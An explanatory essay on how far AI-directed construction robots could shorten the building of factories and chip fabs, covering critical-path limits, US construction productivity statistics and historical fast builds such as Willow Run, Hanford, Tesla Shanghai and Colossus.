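# Construction Robots, Construction Productivity and the Speed of Building Factories

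## How a factory or chip plant gets built, and what sets its speed

Construction robots are machines that do part of the physical work on a building site, such as drilling, welding or moving earth, with little or no human control. Some forecasts of very fast economic growth depend partly on whether such robots, directed by AI, could build factories and chip plants far faster than people do.

The claim is that once AI can do the thinking that human work requires, it can also direct robots to build factories and fabs (semiconductor chip factories) in a fraction of the time human crews take. Those plants would make more robots, which would build more plants, and industrial output would double in about a year instead of every few decades.

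Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would double in about one year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction lags. The lags matter because a plant adds nothing to output until it opens. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* likewise argues that robot production cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

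### From permit to first production

Build time usually means the months from breaking ground to first production, but permitting and environmental review start earlier. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, needs more than 600 permits for its Phoenix site, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024). They cover site development, structure, mechanical and process systems, hazardous materials and the environment. A full federal environmental impact statement can take longer than construction. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* gives an average of 4.5 years for 2013 to 2018. Congress has since exempted some subsidized chip projects from federal environmental review, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes.

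The CHIPS Program Office's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) describes the physical work in detail. The office awards federal subsidies for chip plants, and the project is a campus of four fabs that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, is building near Syracuse.

To prepare the site, equipment operators clear trees, dig out soil, bring in fill and level the ground, while other crews put in drainage, fences and haul roads. Drilling crews then sink foundation piers into bedrock, ironworkers set reinforcing steel, and concrete crews pour the slabs. Workers also lay underground utility lines at this stage. Cranes then lift precast concrete frames into place. Crews build the outer walls and roof from the lower floors up, while carpenters frame the interior partitions.

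Once a floor is enclosed, its mechanical and electrical fit-out can begin. Pipefitters, welders, sheet-metal workers and electricians install pipes, ducts and cables and their supports. Then the production machines, which the chip industry calls tools, arrive. Riggers move each tool into position, the pipe and electrical trades connect it, and specialists calibrate it. First production follows commissioning, the testing and adjusting of installed systems until the plant can run.

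Micron's draft timetable for Fab 1 set out 39 months from the start of the shell to the start of operations. Foundations, shell and other exterior work would take about 12 months, less than a third of the total. It would take about 18 more months to get the building ready for equipment, and about nine more before the fab began operating.

The schedule was also optimistic. The final impact statement extended construction of Fab 1 from about two and a half years to more than four, ending in the third quarter of 2030, according to Construction Briefing's *Construction of semiconductor fabs on Micron’s $100bn campus faces two-year delay*. In a statement to a local television station, quoted by Construction Dive, Micron said it had revised its dates based on the industry's experience with new American fabs. Vertical construction began in July 2026, less than six months after groundbreaking, according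 to w.media's *Micron begins vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule* (2026).

A warehouse goes through the same stages, but it is nearly done once it has a floor, a roof, lights and sprinklers, while a fab at that point is still mostly empty. Semiconductor Digest reported figures for a large fab from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 fabs: 5,600 miles of cabling and 2,000 tools, with an average of 50 process and utility connections per tool. That is about 100,000 connections, many of them carrying gases or chemicals that must not leak. Each of Micron's fabs also needs its own ten-acre utilities building, water treatment, chemical stores, and a yard that separates nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air.

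Work on a chip plant is also more exacting, as well as denser. Footsteps, pumps or a nearby railroad can cause vibration, so engineers stiffen the structure, isolate the piping with springs and set the tools on special bases, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*. The cleanroom, where the chips are made, needs airtight walls and a constant flow of filtered air. Near the end of the job, its builders wear hairnets, gloves, smocks and booties, according to AZ Big Media's *Cleanroom construction mirrors semiconductor growth*.

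### Why building sites are hard for robots

A welding arm in a car plant is fixed in place, and every car reaches it in the same position, so engineers can spread the cost of programming one weld over hundreds of thousands of cars. A robot on a building site has to travel to its work, and the route can change during the week. The corridor it used on Monday may hold a stack of ductwork on Thursday. The same building will probably never be built again.

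This is much of why most construction automation happens away from the site, in plants that make walls, floors and beams. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* attributes this to shifting layouts, moving people and machines, safety risks and unreliable network connections. Pilots of driverless pavers and rollers, it says, have gone better than pilots of robots that tie reinforcing steel or drill ceilings. Cynthia Brosque, who teaches construction robotics at Stanford, told Kayt Sukel of *Civil Engineering* magazine that robots suit an empty site but have trouble with the clutter that follows the foundation. She also asked where the robot charges, who stores it, and how it reaches the fourth floor if the site has no elevator yet.

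Workers are the largest source of crowding on site. A big fab project can have about 10,000 of them there in a day, Joycelyn Yue of the contractor Skanska writes for the trade association SEMI. Several trades need to work in the same stretch of ceiling, and each must leave room for the next.

Errors also add up from one trade to the next. Suppose a column stands 10 millimeters east of its planned position, a crew fixes a bracket 6 millimeters too far east on the column, and another crew mounts a pipe support 4 millimeters too far east on the bracket. Each crew may have stayed within its own tolerance, but the support is now 20 millimeters from its position in the building information model, the shared 3D digital model of the building. A pipefitter sees the gap and cuts the pipe to fit, but a robot that takes its coordinates from the model has to measure the real building first and then determine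 how to handle the difference.

Better AI should remove some of these difficulties. Binder points out that industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but needed costly advance programming because they could not see their surroundings or decide what to do. If AI lets them do both, one-of-a-kind buildings become much less of an obstacle. Fabs are also more repetitive than most buildings. Micron's four fabs will share one layout, and TSMC is copying an existing fab in Tainan as closely as the Arizona site and local rules allow. Crowding, charging and access are physical problems, though, so even a smarter robot would have to wait until the ceiling is free to work on.

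### Labor hours, cost and build time

People who make claims about construction robots often fail to distinguish between a job's labor hours, its cost, and how long the owner waits for a working plant.

Suppose a robot halves the labor hours of a drilling crew that was already two weeks ahead of the pipefitters. The contractor saves wages, but the pipefitters finish on the same day as before. If the contractor instead adds a night shift of pipefitters, the plant may open earlier, although labor hours have not fallen and the cost has probably risen.

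According to Exyte, a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and, in the United States, 38 months from permitting and design to the start of wafer production. If each worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, that implies an average workforce of roughly 4,700 to 6,300 people. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives a similar figure of 6,000 construction workers. Exyte puts the cost of the facility at $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion, and process equipment accounts for much of the rest. Even if robots built the facility for nothing, the owner would save less than a third of the investment.

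Comparisons between countries show that labor costs, construction costs and construction time are only loosely connected. American labor in the fab trades costs four or five times as much per hour as Asian labor, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity*. Yet Blaschitz says building a fab in the West costs only about twice as much as in Taiwan and takes about twice as long. His Taiwanese example took about 20 months, though that figure may not include permitting and design, as the American one does. He credits a very good supply chain and the experience of Taiwanese builders, who do the same job every day and so can work from drawings that omit half the detail a Western crew would want. If he is right, a forecast that robots will double the speed of American construction is less dramatic than it sounds, because human crews in Taiwan already achieve much of that gain.

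### The critical path

Build time depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest finish. Suppose building a factory takes five tasks.

| Task | Duration | Must wait for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | 4 months | nothing | month 4 |
| B. Frame and enclosure | 5 months | A | month 9 |
| C. Mechanical and electrical fit-out | 8 months | B | month 17 |
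| D. Manufacture and delivery of the machines | 15 months | nothing | month 15 |
| E. Machine installation and commissioning | 7 months | C and D | month 24 |

The critical path is A, B, C, E, and it takes 24 months. The machines arrive two months before the building is ready for them, so speeding up their manufacture would not shorten the project. Halving the fit-out from eight months to four shortens the project by only two months, because the building is then ready in month 13 but the machines still arrive in month 15. The critical path is now D and E. Even if robots did all the work on the building overnight, the project would still finish in month 22.

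Real projects have many such chains, and many of them run outside the site. Micron's first fab depends on utilities and county agencies to expand a substation and build a gas line, a 22-mile water main and wastewater works. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that long-lead mechanical and electrical systems have often arrived late, even when contractors ordered them well in advance and suppliers confirmed the orders. It also describes a fab project that saved eight weeks without robots, largely by setting up a central digital hub to track progress and risks. Some delays have nothing to do with construction. The Congressional Research Service found that uncertain federal funding and weak customer demand had both shifted fab schedules.

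A shortage of skilled labor can delay an entire project. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the expertise to install equipment in a semiconductor plant. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* calls the shortage of pipefitters, welders, electricians and carpenters the greatest challenge in fab construction, with specialists such as tool calibrators especially scarce. Robots able to do these jobs would shorten the critical path, but ones that lay out floors or haul soil would not ease the shortage.

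### How much time faster work can save

A short formula puts a limit on the gain. Let T be the original build time, p the share of the critical path that robots speed up, and s the number of times faster they do it. The work that robots do not touch still takes (1 − p) × T. The work they speed up used to take p × T and now takes p × T / s. Adding the two gives

new build time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

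Computer scientists know the same relation as Amdahl's law, which limits what a program gains from extra processors.

If a plant takes 24 months to build and robots do 30% of the critical path ten times faster than people, the build time falls to 24 × (0.7 + 0.03), or about 17.5 months. Infinitely fast robots would cut it only to 16.8 months. To bring it down to six months, robots working at ten times human speed would have to do about 83% of the critical path. Even if their work took no time, they would have to do at least 75%.

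| Share of critical path sped up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20.4 months | 17.5 months | 16.8 months |
| 0.5 | 18.0 months | 13.2 months | 12.0 months |
| 0.75 | 15.0 months | 7.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.9 | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

Until robots cover most of the critical path, the range of jobs they can do matters more than their speed at any one of them. In Micron's draft timetable, foundations and shell take 12 of the 39 months, so 27 months would remain even if robots did that work instantly. If they did both that work and the 18 months of fit-out ten times faster, the total would drop to about a year. That assumes robots could speed up all 30 months, but some of that time is spent on inspections or waiting for concrete to gain strength and deliveries to arrive.

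For a fixed plan, the formula gives the shortest possible build time. The actual time may be longer, because another chain of tasks can become critical. In the five-task factory, halving the fit-out time means p = 1/3 and s = 2. The formula gives 20 months, but the build takes 22 because the machines arrive late. Builders can also shorten the build by changing the plan. If a workshop assembles pipe racks while the foundations are still going in, that work leaves the critical path, and the build time can fall below the formula's minimum for the old plan.

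Robots could also raise s by working longer hours. A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a crew on a 40-hour week. But big fab projects already run well beyond 40 hours. Micron planned to work from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., seven days a week, if the town would permit it. That is 112 hours a week, so working around the clock would speed up the work by a factor of 1.5 at most, and any further gain would have to come from doing the tasks faster.

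## The record of US construction productivity since 1950

Robots that did site work several times faster than people would be a major change from the past half century. According to official figures, the average American construction worker produces less today than in 1970, despite better tools, while output per worker in the rest of the economy has more than doubled.

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) measures construction's labor productivity from 1950 to 2020 as inflation-adjusted value added (revenue less purchased materials and services) per full-time-equivalent worker. Through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, it grew faster than labor productivity in the whole economy. By 1970 it had begun to fall, and it kept falling by about 1% a year. In 2020 it was about 40% below its 1970 level and also below its 1950 level.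 Total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labor, followed the same pattern. Over the same 70 years, labor productivity in manufacturing rose more than ninefold.

Other estimates are less severe. Goldman Sachs puts the fall in productivity from 1970 to 2024 at 30%. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) cites a McKinsey series in which value added per hour was roughly flat, with the 2010 figure 1.1 times that of 1947, partly because the series starts early enough to include the years when productivity was rising.

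### How a price index can create a false decline

Statisticians measure real construction output by dividing total spending by a deflator, a price index used to remove the effect of inflation. If the deflator overstates inflation, measured output and productivity will be too low.

Suppose a crew built a warehouse in 2000 for $1 million, and in 2020 a crew of the same size, working the same hours, built one for $1.8 million. An exact copy of the old warehouse would have cost $1.5 million in 2020, and the other $300,000 paid for better insulation and sprinklers. The right deflator is therefore 1.5, so real output is $1.8 million / 1.5 = $1.2 million, and productivity has risen by 20%. If a statistician had no price index for warehouses and used one for houses that had doubled over the same period, measured real output would be $1.8 million / 2 = $0.9 million, and productivity would appear to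 have fallen by 10%.

Before 1997, statisticians deflated all nonresidential building with an average of a house price index and a contractor's cost index, according to Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy (2025) in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*. Errors in the index for single-family houses still affect nearly half of measured construction output.

Some deflators track the price of inputs instead of finished buildings, so they can understate productivity gains from robots. Potter notes that one widely used index tracks the price of a fixed basket of 200 hours of labor plus set amounts of steel, cement and lumber. If robots halve the labor hours on a building and the contractor cuts the price by 20%, the basket still costs the same, so the identical building counts as 20% less output. Official productivity then rises by only 60%, even though actual productivity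 has doubled.

The measured trend in US construction productivity depends almost entirely on the deflator. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction prices and general prices both rose by about 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1969. After that, the general index rose by 3.37% a year and the construction index by 5.47%. If both indexes start at the same level, a gap of that size leaves the construction index about 2.7 times as high as the general one after 50 years. When they replaced the construction deflator with the general one, the decline in construction productivity disappeared and the sector nearly kept pace with the economy.

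The construction deflator could still be right, since building may really have become more expensive. But materials prices rose about as fast as prices in general, wages only slightly faster, and profit margins barely moved. So either builders now use more labor and materials for the same building, or the deflator became much less accurate around the end of the 1960s and has kept drifting since.

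### Counting houses instead of dollars

Goolsbee and Syverson got around this problem by dividing the number of homes completed each year by the number of workers in homebuilding. Single-family builders finished 2.63 houses per worker in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For apartments, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. An older series fell further, from 3.1 homes per worker in the early 1970s to 2.1 around 2000, but its worker count includes people who repair and remodel homes. Renovation has roughly doubled as a share of residential construction spending since 1970, as Potter points out, so some of that drop comes from workers who were not building new homes.

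Houses have also grown larger. The square footage built per worker rose by about 0.5% a year in single-family construction from 1990 to 2020, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the wider economy, and showed no clear trend in apartment construction. These figures do not support a steep decline, but they make it unlikely that a bad deflator is hiding normal growth.

Goolsbee and Syverson offer two further pieces of evidence, both weaker. Output per unit of purchased materials rose until the late 1960s and then fell for half a century, as labor productivity did. This calculation uses the same suspect output deflator, so it is not an independent check. They also tested whether business moves toward the states where builders are most productive, as it would in a healthy market. In census data from 1972 to 2017, productive states gained no share of national construction and, if anything,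 lost some. But a state's value per worker can be high because its buildings are expensive rather than because its builders are efficient, and such a state would not be expected to attract more work.

Square footage also leaves out improvements in quality, such as better wiring, windows and heating. Garcia and Molloy estimated how much of this improvement the official house price index misses. They first used builders' cost guides to price eight types of house with fixed specifications, down to the kitchen countertops. Those costs rose by 3.2% a year from 1987 to 2019, the same rate as the official index, which suggests no bias. They then used tax assessors' ratings and found that highly rated new homes sold for about 18% more than others of similar size and features. Even if every new home had been low quality in 1987 and high quality in 2019, the index would have been off by only about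 0.5 percentage points a year. A statistical method for bounding the effect of unmeasured features gave a maximum bias of 0.8 points a year.

Across the whole industry, and including other errors, the bias is less than 0.75 percentage points a year. Correcting for it makes productivity flat from 1987 to 2019 instead of declining. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated* makes a similar correction and estimates that productivity fell by 0.3% a year from 1990 to 2024, rather than 1.0%. The safest conclusion is that construction productivity has stagnated since about 1970 and that mismeasurement accounts for part of the drop in the official series.

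Errors in counting workers probably do not explain the industry's weak measured productivity. Contractors tend to leave undocumented workers' hours off the books, and Noahpinion observes in *What happened to construction productivity* that missing hours make productivity look better than it is.

### Faster tasks, slower buildings

Individual tasks have a better record than whole buildings, at least in one study. Goodrum, Haas and Glover compared the labor listed in cost guides for 200 construction tasks in 1976 and 1998, and found an average productivity gain of 31%. But Potter made a similar comparison of 40 tasks, using guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003, and found no average improvement. He also compared whole houses, which took 85 hours of labor per 100 square feet in 1962, 82 in 1969 and about 86.5 today.

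Construction tasks can get faster without reducing the total time if there are more of them to do. Framers now install more metal ties to protect against wind and earthquakes, for example, and safety measures also take time. Drywall replaced plaster, and power tools, roof trusses and prefabricated windows spread to nearly every site, yet building costs kept rising.

Build times have not improved either. The average single-family house took 6.2 months from start to completion in the mid-1980s and 7.0 months in 2019, according to Garcia and Molloy.

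### The exception: industrial buildings

Factories are the part of construction that matters most for an industrial explosion, and their record looks much better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's labor-market statistics agency, measures industrial building separately, using a price index made for new industrial buildings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics index for 2006 to 2016 includes these years:

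| Year | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2007 | 96 | 102 | 106 |
| 2009 | 96 | 147 | 153 |
| 2010 | 97 | 112 | 116 |
| 2013 | 111 | 140 | 126 |
| 2015 | 113 | 209 | 184 |
| 2016 | 117 | 196 | 168 |

Growth averaged 5.3% a year from 2006 to 2016, a high rate for any industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) extends the series to 2024 and revises the figures from 2017 on. It shows a gain from 2007 to 2019 and a much larger one from 2019 to 2024. Output per hour rose by a record 45.7% in 2023 and another 16.0% in 2024, for a total of 69% over the two years.

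Output rose by about 74% in two years while hours rose by only about 3%, but crews did not become 69% faster in that time. The earlier figures are odd in the same way. Output rose by 45% from 2007 to 2009 on almost unchanged hours, and the industry lost most of the gain in 2010. Growth to 2016 is only 1.3% a year when measured from 2009 instead of 2006.

The bureau counts the hours of the firms that run industrial projects but leaves out the hours of the subcontractors they hire, so a general contractor who hands more work to subcontractors will seem more productive. This omission made little difference in the earlier decade. When the bureau's economists included subcontractors, the gain from 2006 to 2016 was 71% instead of 68%. The published figures for 2023 and 2024 have no such correction. In ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data*, Paul Teicholz, a Stanford engineer who has long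 studied the subject, said it was too early to trust even the earlier estimates, because the labor categories and the deflator are so hard to get right.

Errors in the deflator could explain part of the gain of 2023 and 2024, but probably not all of it. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows that the price index for new industrial buildings doubled between June 2007 and February 2026. To wipe out the gain, factory prices would have had to rise 69% more than the index did in those two years, which is hard to believe. A smaller error is likely. Garcia and Molloy warn that official figures probably understated growth in nonresidential output in 2021 and 2022, when input costs were soaring. Part of the jump in 2023 may therefore be earlier growth that the statistics had missed.

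The factory boom probably explains more. A chip plant contains far more expensive pipework and air-handling equipment than an ordinary factory, and the price of that equipment counts toward the contractor's output. When the mix of projects shifts toward such plants, output per hour rises even if nobody works any faster. Shifts in the mix have misled people before. Potter recounts that an economist who studied the slump of 1968 to 1978 blamed most of it on workers moving from heavy civil projects to houses, which need more labor per dollar of output.

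Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update*, expects manufacturing construction to be one of the two biggest decliners in 2026. If output per hour falls back over the next few years as it did in 2010, the boom was largely responsible for the leap after 2022. For now, the gains up to 2016 are fair evidence that factory builders have done better than homebuilders, but the later leap is poor evidence of faster work, and none of these figures measures build time.

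### Why productivity stalled, and what robots would change

Construction productivity has also slumped outside the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson report that it fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which the OECD publishes figures. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole. American rules alone can therefore explain only part of the problem.

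**Land-use rules and small firms.** D'Amico, Glaeser, Gyourko and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated* that homes built per construction worker stagnated from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell sharply. The rise shows that homebuilding can become more productive, and they blame local land-use controls for the decline. They argue that rules that keep projects small also keep builders small, and that small builders lack the volume to keep costs down and have little reason to invest in new methods.

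The Cato Institute's *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated* notes that patents per employee rose and fell together in construction and manufacturing through the 1950s, but after 1970 they soared in manufacturing and declined in construction. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* estimates that homebuilding would be roughly 60% more productive with firms as large as those in manufacturing, if half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since productive firms also tend to grow large.

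Estimates of the damage from regulation vary widely. Goldman Sachs puts it at 0.7 percentage points of growth a year since the 1960s. Sveikauskas and colleagues, who studied changes in regulation state by state, put it at only about 0.1%. Garcia and Molloy suspect that year-to-year data are too noisy to reveal the full effect. Their comparison of about 300 metropolitan areas finds slower growth where rules are stricter, but all the local factors in their final version together explain only 24% of the differences between places.

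Small firms would be slow to adopt robots, because a builder who puts up five houses a year cannot keep an expensive machine busy. Large industrial sites would get them first. Large contractors build chip plants on huge sites, so firm size gives little reason to expect robots to fail there.

**Permitting.** Of the kinds of regulation Garcia and Molloy examined, slow approvals had the strongest link with weak productivity growth. Robots would not speed up approvals. If a plant needs 12 months of permitting and 24 of construction, doubling the speed of construction cuts the total from 36 months to 24, and permitting's share of that time rises from a third to half.

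Work on a typical building is fragmented among many subcontractors who barely coordinate. They work from sparse drawings and fill the gaps with habit and shared know-how. Potter argues that a new method disrupts this arrangement because somebody has to pay for extra design and training and accept the risk of a costly mistake. A drilling robot owned by one subcontractor would leave these problems in place. A single firm whose robots did the work of several trades could avoid many of the handoffs, but it would need far more complete drawings than human crews do.

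Homebuilding involves little repetition. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year, but only about a million new single-family houses. Those houses are built on sites with different soil, slopes and utility connections, under some 20,000 permitting authorities. Factory-built housing was supposed to solve this, but its share of new homes has fallen from about a third at its peak between 1960 and 1970 to 5% now, Goldman Sachs reports. Potter explains that buildings are bulky, so each factory can serve only customers within about a day's drive, and the modules need extra structure to survive the trip.

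Robots that need careful programming for each job would run into the same problem. If AI removes that need, as Binder expects, it could change construction productivity more under this explanation than under any of the others.

**Slow mechanization.** Builders already had bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers in the 1950s. According to Goldman Sachs, industrial machines rose from 4% of construction costs in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then fell to 10% in the 1970s and stayed there. The rise came while construction productivity was growing, which is encouraging for anyone who expects robots to restart that growth.

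Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold from 1950 to 2020, faster than the economy's, with no slowdown after 1970. Capital per worker also rose. Adding more of the same kinds of equipment did not raise measured productivity, so the case for robots depends on their doing work that existing machines cannot, such as fitting pipes and pulling cable.

Even mechanization on that scale need not resemble the tenfold gain that some growth forecasts expect from workers directed by AI. Output per hour of human labor would rise sharply as robots replaced people, because the same work would take fewer human hours, but the owner might still wait just as long for the plant. Construction can also be fast when output per hour is low, and some of the fastest industrial builds in history used labor lavishly.

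## Industrial plants built at record speed, from 1941 to today

Construction productivity has been flat for half a century, but a few builders have put up large plants very quickly without relying on robots, both before and during that period.

| Plant | Work began | First output | Build time | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bomber plant, Michigan | April 1941 | September 1942 | 17 months | 19 months later |
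| Hanford B Reactor, Washington State | August 1943 | September 1944 | 13 months | 4 months later |
| Tesla factory, Shanghai | January 2019 | September 2019 | 8 months | 4 to 9 months later |
| Colossus data center, Memphis | May 2024 | July 2024 | under 3 months | about 6 weeks later, on xAI's count |

Colossus had a head start because its building already existed. TSMC started two fabs, one in Japan and one in Arizona, a year apart and finished them at about the same time.

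### Willow Run: a fast building and a slow start

In early 1941 the US government wanted Ford to make parts for the B-24, a four-engine bomber. Ford offered to build whole aircraft instead, on a moving assembly line in a factory more than a mile long. Henry Ford already owned the farmland for the site, so nobody had to buy land.

A scholarly *Chronology* of the plant and its workers' housing dates the groundbreaking to April 18, 1941, and the first finished bomber to September 10, 1942. A photograph from The Henry Ford museum, *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground*, is dated September 1940, which is hard to believe because the Army did not issue its letters of intent for the bombers until February 1941.

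The builders overlapped nearly every stage of the work. Roof steel arrived two weeks after groundbreaking, and Ford held a dedication ceremony nine days before crews poured the concrete floor, according to Don Sherman in the *Belleville Area Independent*. Five main contractors put up the building in sections, and workers sealed off each finished section with plywood so that production could start there while construction continued next door. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* says parts of the plant were producing by September 1941, five months after groundbreaking, while Sherman gives the date as November.

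Tooling the plant was a bigger job than constructing the building. According to an account in the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 men and women worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the tooling. The bomber had 1,225,000 parts, and making them took more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would have needed.

Willow Run finished only 56 bombers in 1942. Monthly output rose to 37 in January 1943 and 146 in April, but the Army was still confronting Ford over missed schedules that August. The plant reached the rate Ford had promised, about one bomber an hour, in April 1944, when it built 453 in 468 working hours. That was three years after groundbreaking, and constructing the building took much less than half of that time.

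The Henry Ford museum blames the government's constant design changes, each of which meant reworking an assembly line that Ford had designed for a fixed product. Labor was also a problem. The plant was 35 miles from Detroit, and the first public housing for its workers did not open until February 1943. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100.

Histories of Willow Run often quote a peak workforce of 42,506, in June 1943, which counts the people who built bombers there, not those who built the factory. A year later, employment had fallen by a third and output had risen several times over, partly because of better methods. For example, a permanent fixture cut one job on the center wing section from 250 hours to one. But Ford had also agreed in April 1943 to send some of the work to other manufacturers, so the gain in output per worker looks larger than it was.

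### Hanford: building before the design was finished

The B Reactor was the world's first full-scale reactor for producing plutonium. The chemical company DuPont designed and built it for the atomic bomb project. Sources differ on how long this took because they count from different starting points.

Sources give different start dates for the construction of Hanford's B Reactor, which went into operation on September 26, 1944. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 7, 1943, nearly 16 months earlier. Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October 1943, the month DuPont's designers released the reactor plans and about 11 months before operators loaded the fuel. The often-quoted figure of 13 months fits a start on August 27, 1943, when crews broke ground for the cooling-water plant, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Work on the reactor itself did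 not begin until February 1944 and took about six and a half months.

The engineers could start with the cooling plant because they already knew that water would cool the reactor and roughly how much power the reactor would produce. DuPont built much of Hanford this way. The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization in charge of the bomb project, wrote in its official history that design ran alongside the research. The last drawings were ready in March 1945, the month construction officially ended. Crews sometimes worked from handwritten notes or sketches, according to *Projects & Facilities*, an archived web page about the reactor.

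DuPont installed equipment to strip dissolved gases from the river water and built a plant to remove its minerals, but the reactors turned out to need neither.

Another guess spared the project a large loss of power. Physicists had specified 1,500 fuel tubes, but a DuPont engineer raised the total to 2,004 by filling in the corners of the design as a safety margin. Soon after startup the reactor shut itself down because fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons a chain reaction needs. The physicists calculated that 1,600 tubes would yield only 94 megawatts, while all 2,004 would yield 216, close to the 250 that DuPont had designed for. With the extra tubes, B Reactor reached full power in February 1945.

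DuPont also had advantages that no private builder has today. The government took over more than 400,000 acres under its war powers and moved out about 1,500 residents, some with two days' notice. The War Production Board gave the project its highest priority for materials. When a Senate committee began asking questions about the land, the secretary of war persuaded its chairman, Harry Truman, to drop the matter.

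Hanford's construction workforce averaged 22,000 and peaked at about 45,000 in June 1944. Only some of these people worked on B Reactor, because the workforce was also building two other reactors, three separation plants, a town and its own camp.

### Tesla Shanghai: 168 days or eight months?

Tesla broke ground in Shanghai on January 7, 2019, and was making trial cars eight months later, by Epoch AI's count. Tesla has also said that the plant took 168 days, but that figure counts only working days, from the permits to the finished plant. This is nearly eight months at five working days a week, or about six and a half months at six, so the two figures cover much the same period.

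Neither period includes the preparation before groundbreaking or extends to the first deliveries. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and bought the land that October. The first buyers, who were Tesla employees, received their cars on December 30, 2019, almost 12 months after groundbreaking.

The start of production went far better than at Willow Run. In January 2020 Tesla reported that the line had demonstrated a rate of more than 3,000 cars a week, which matches the 150,000 a year planned for the first phase. The demonstration excluded local production of battery packs, which had only just begun. After a pandemic shutdown, sales of Shanghai-built cars did not indicate sustained production at roughly that rate until about June.

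Much of the difference came from the product. Ford was learning to make aircraft, and the design kept changing. Tesla had already spent two difficult years learning to mass-produce the same car in California, and it used a simplified version of that production line in Shanghai. The city helped by granting permits in stages, so crews could start on one part of the job while Tesla waited for approval of another.

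Shanghai is still a fair benchmark for fast factory building. Epoch AI used it as one in an April 2026 study, and estimated that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, while an equivalent one in the West takes two years or more.

### Colossus: four months inside an old factory

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data center to train AI models. Musk announced in early September 2024 that 100,000 Nvidia chips were online, 122 days after work began. Training had started in July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that only 19 days had passed between the arrival of the first equipment and the first training run. xAI then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

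xAI spent the 122 days converting a former Electrolux appliance factory that already had a floor, a roof and road access. It therefore skipped most of tasks A and B of the five-task factory described earlier, the foundations and the frame, and began with the fit-out. This makes other conversions a fairer comparison. Epoch AI says that Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, and that such a conversion in the United States can take as little as six months.

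Colossus was still quick by that standard, partly because a data center is repetitive. Suppliers assembled and tested its liquid-cooled racks off site, with 64 chips in each. Crews had to place about 1,600 nearly identical racks and connect them to power, water and the network. A fab, by contrast, has many kinds of tools, each with its own gas and chemical lines.

Electricity was harder to get than racks. The local grid could not supply enough at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them before it had air permits. Outside analysts doubted that the site had enough power in September 2024 to run all 100,000 chips at once. If they were right, xAI installed the machines in 122 days but reached full output later.

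### Two TSMC fabs

TSMC was in charge of building both its fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and its first fab in Arizona. The Kumamoto fab won praise for its speed, while the Arizona fab became a symbol of American delay.

| Stage | Kumamoto | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to start of construction | 5 months (November 2021 to April 2022) | 11 months (May 2020 to April 2021) |
| Start of construction to finished building (Kumamoto) or first tools (Arizona) | 20 months (to December 2023) | 20 months (to December 2022) |
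| From then to volume production | 12 months (to December 2024) | 22 to 24 months (to late 2024) |
| Total | 37 months | 53 to 55 months |

Arizona's builders took about as long as Kumamoto's to get the building ready for tools. The comparison is rough because Arizona's first tools arrived while much of the building was unfinished, but it suggests that slow concrete and steel work was not the main problem. About six months of the gap arose before construction began, and most of the rest came while crews were installing and connecting the tools.

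**Permits.** C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, complained in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had spent $35 million helping to write 18,000 rules where none existed for this kind of plant. Permits probably account for some of the six months before groundbreaking, though TSMC also used that time for financing and choosing a site. They may have slowed the later stages too, but the timeline doesn't show by how much.

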